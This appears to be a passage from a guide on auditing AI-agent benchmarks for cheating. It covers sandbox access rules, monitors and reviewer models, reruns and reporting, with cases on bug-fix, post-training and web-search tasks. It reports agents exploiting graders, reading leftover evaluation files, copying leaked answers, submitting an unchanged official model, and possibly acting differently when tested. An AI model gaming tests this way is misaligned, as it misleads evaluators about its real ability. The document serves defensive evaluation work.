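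Up to three rounds of auditing and repair reduced the exploitable share to under 10% on the four benchmarks that responded well (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro), and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits. Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, so a different agent might find flaws it missed.

The audit also covers much more than improper data access. Only two of the ten benchmarks, WebArena and MLE-bench (a set of machine-learning competitions), had a major flaw that let agents reach the answers. Most of the other major flaws let agents exploit the grader.

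An audit fits between building the test and running it:

1. Write the access specification and build the harness.
2. Audit the benchmark, repair it and audit it again, until the auditor finds nothing or the remaining flaws require a new design.
3. Check that an empty submission scores zero and that the reference solution passes.
4. Run a pilot with the strongest agent and read its transcripts.
5. Start the full evaluation, and add any new form of cheating to the next audit.

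The pilot can include a task that nobody can solve honestly, so that any pass reveals cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that could read files left by earlier evaluations. They passed all 47 contract-analysis cases, compared with 68.1% in a clean sandbox without tools. One case was accidentally impossible, and their success on it exposed the cheating. The 31.9-point difference is weaker evidence because it may partly reflect the loss of tools.

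An evaluator could plant such a case, but it belongs in the pilot rather than the scored run, because Anthropic found that agents often look for workarounds when a task is impossible.

### Case one: old bugs in public repositories

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure how well an agent fixes bugs, using bugs that maintainers fixed years ago. The answers are public, but the task does not need the live web. The access specification allows the code before the fix, its earlier history, and the libraries and documentation available at that time.

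The evaluator removes all later commits and confirms that the agent can no longer open the commit containing the fix. The agent installs packages from a mirror frozen at the date of the bug, has no other network access, and cannot use the model developer's own search tool. The unit tests stay outside the sandbox until scoring. Installed programs should also predate the fix, unlike the copy of jq in Cursor's test.

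The monitor checks whether the agent tried to open a connection, searched git's stored objects, or read other copies of the project. Its reviewer models also compare the agent's patch with the official fix. A match does not prove copying, because a small bug may have only one natural repair. The reviewer models therefore also need to find where in the trajectory the agent obtained the fix.

With these measures, flags should be rare enough for a person to read them all. If the person confirms a violation, the evaluator closes the route and reruns the task for every agent, since others may have used it undetected. If a rerun is impossible, the evaluator can count the run as a failure and report how many scores this affected.

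The main remaining doubt is whether the agent memorised the fix in training. Evaluators can compare its results with those on private tasks or on bugs fixed after the model's release. Jain also raises the problem that a model may change its behaviour if it infers that it is being tested, and sealing the sandbox does not prevent this.

### Case two: ten hours to train a model

A task like PostTrainBench needs web access, but the test questions are also online. The specification therefore allows open research but forbids using the test data or finished models, or using the grading service to produce training examples.

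The strongest preventive measure is to compute the final score on newly written questions that the agent has never had access to. The agent can then practise on the public benchmark, and memorising its answers will not help much with the final score. If the evaluator must use the public questions for the final score, the prompt should name the forbidden datasets, and a proxy can block their known addresses. The evaluator should keep the access key for any language-model grader outside the sandbox, behind a service that accepts only grading requests.

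*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* describes two further safeguards. The agents cannot change the evaluation scripts, and the system records a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the content, for every data source, so an auditor can determine which data trained each model.

The monitor compares the training files with the test questions, checks the log of outside services, and traces the submitted model back to the assigned base model. Fingerprints of the official models would catch an agent that submits one unchanged, as Kimi K2.5 did. A language model or a person must compare meanings to find reworded test questions.

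Resetting flagged runs to the base model's score, as PostTrainBench does, works as a penalty, but an evaluator who wants to measure ability should block the improper access and repeat the run. Rank and colleagues estimate that a graphics processor costs up to about $30 per run. Repeating the runs behind Claude Opus 4.6's 12 flags would cost at most about $360, plus the fees for using Claude, which is a small expense compared with losing most of its HumanEval results.

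Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may miss violations or flag honest runs, and they give no error rates for it. A public training set may also contain disguised test questions that neither the agent nor the judge recognises. New test questions reduce this uncertainty more than a better judge would, because they make undetected copies of the old questions less useful.

### Case three: a web-search benchmark with leaked answers

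An evaluator who wants to measure web research cannot simply disconnect the agent, because it needs something to search. The evaluator can either give it the live web with known leaks blocked or a fixed collection of documents.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 live web access when testing it on Humanity's Last Exam, with a blocklist on both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed every transcript, people checked the ones it flagged, and Anthropic marked answers wrong where a leak was confirmed. An improved detector later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. This small correction is reassuring only if the detector found most of the leaks.

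The monitor should check whether each page the agent retrieves contains both the question and its answer. In their study of search agents, Wang and colleagues recorded 39 retrievals of such pages on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The agent had the correct answer in 3 of the 39 cases when it retrieved the page and in 35 one step later. Wang and colleagues counted steps with no answer as wrong, which exaggerates the change, but the agent usually got its answer from the leak. Search results that link to benchmark sites are a useful early warning, but they aren't enough to disqualify a run because the agent may never open the pages.

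Monitoring is much harder when a company sells the search agent as a service and shows only the agent's final answer and the pages it visited. Wang and colleagues had to match those pages to the questions and check them by hand. They found that Gemini Deep Research had visited a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so comparing the scores would have given almost no sign of this.

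A fixed document collection makes an agent's searches easier to inspect and repeat. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026) replaces the live web used in BrowseComp with documents that people have verified. According to *CORE* (2026), a paper on search agents, BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, including misleading ones that resemble useful sources. The original BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

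The search program also has a large effect on scores. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by matching words, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which represents meaning numerically. An evaluator comparing agents should give them all the same search program, or report each agent and its search program as one system.

A restricted collection can still leak. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. The evaluator has to check the collection for the questions' source material as well as for copies of the benchmark.

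On the live web, the best way to handle a flagged answer is to block the leaking page and rerun the question, as Anthropic did with its multi-agent BrowseComp test. If the evaluator cannot rerun the question, marking the answer wrong gives a cautious score. In a fixed collection of documents, the evaluator can delete the leaking document and rerun the question for every agent.

Unknown copies of the benchmark may still inflate a score on the live web, while a score on a fixed collection may not predict how well the agent handles the live web's size and constant change. *CORE* addresses size with a version of BrowseComp-Plus in which the agent searches more than 553 million web documents, collected independently of the benchmark. Such a collection may contain leaked answers, so the evaluator would need to scan it for them first.

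### What to report

Readers need enough detail to judge which routes were open and how the evaluator corrected the score. For the bug-fixing case, a report might contain the following entries, with invented figures:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Network policy | No internet access; package mirror frozen at the date of each bug |
| History treatment | Starting commit and its ancestors only; fixing commits confirmed absent |
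| Test-set status | 500 public tasks; unit tests hidden until scoring |
| Monitor design | Two language models with the official fixes; a person checked every flag |
| Monitor error rates | Caught 45 of 50 known violations; flagged 6 of 200 clean runs |
| Flagged runs | 14 flagged, 9 confirmed as violations |
| Score before correction | 62.0% |
| Score with confirmed violations as failures | 60.2% |
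| Score after rerunning those nine tasks | 61.4% |

The last three rows show how much the result depends on how flagged runs are treated. All nine violations had produced passes, and the agent solved six of those tasks when they were rerun. An evaluator who changes the network for the whole benchmark should instead rerun every task and report both full scores, as Cursor did.

Error rates are the item most easily left out, as they were for Cursor's auditor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) offers a better example. Its judges rate each response from 0 to 10, and the researchers set the flagging threshold so that 5% of clean examples in a separate validation set exceed it. They set a different threshold for each judge and environment, because judges use the scale differently, and they also report the hit rate.

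These figures let a reader interpret a count of flags. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a judge would flag about four of 84 clean runs, so 12 flags would suggest that some violations were real but not prove that all 12 were. The evaluator should also say how the known violations in the validation set arose, because planted violations may be easier to detect than those a capable agent commits.

CAISI recommends sharing transcripts too. The SWE-bench repository hosts logs from leaderboard submissions, which let outsiders assess the effect of the git-history loophole after it was discovered. An evaluator with a private test set can share transcripts from a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest hidden. If even that would reveal too much, CAISI suggests publishing the configuration and the review method.
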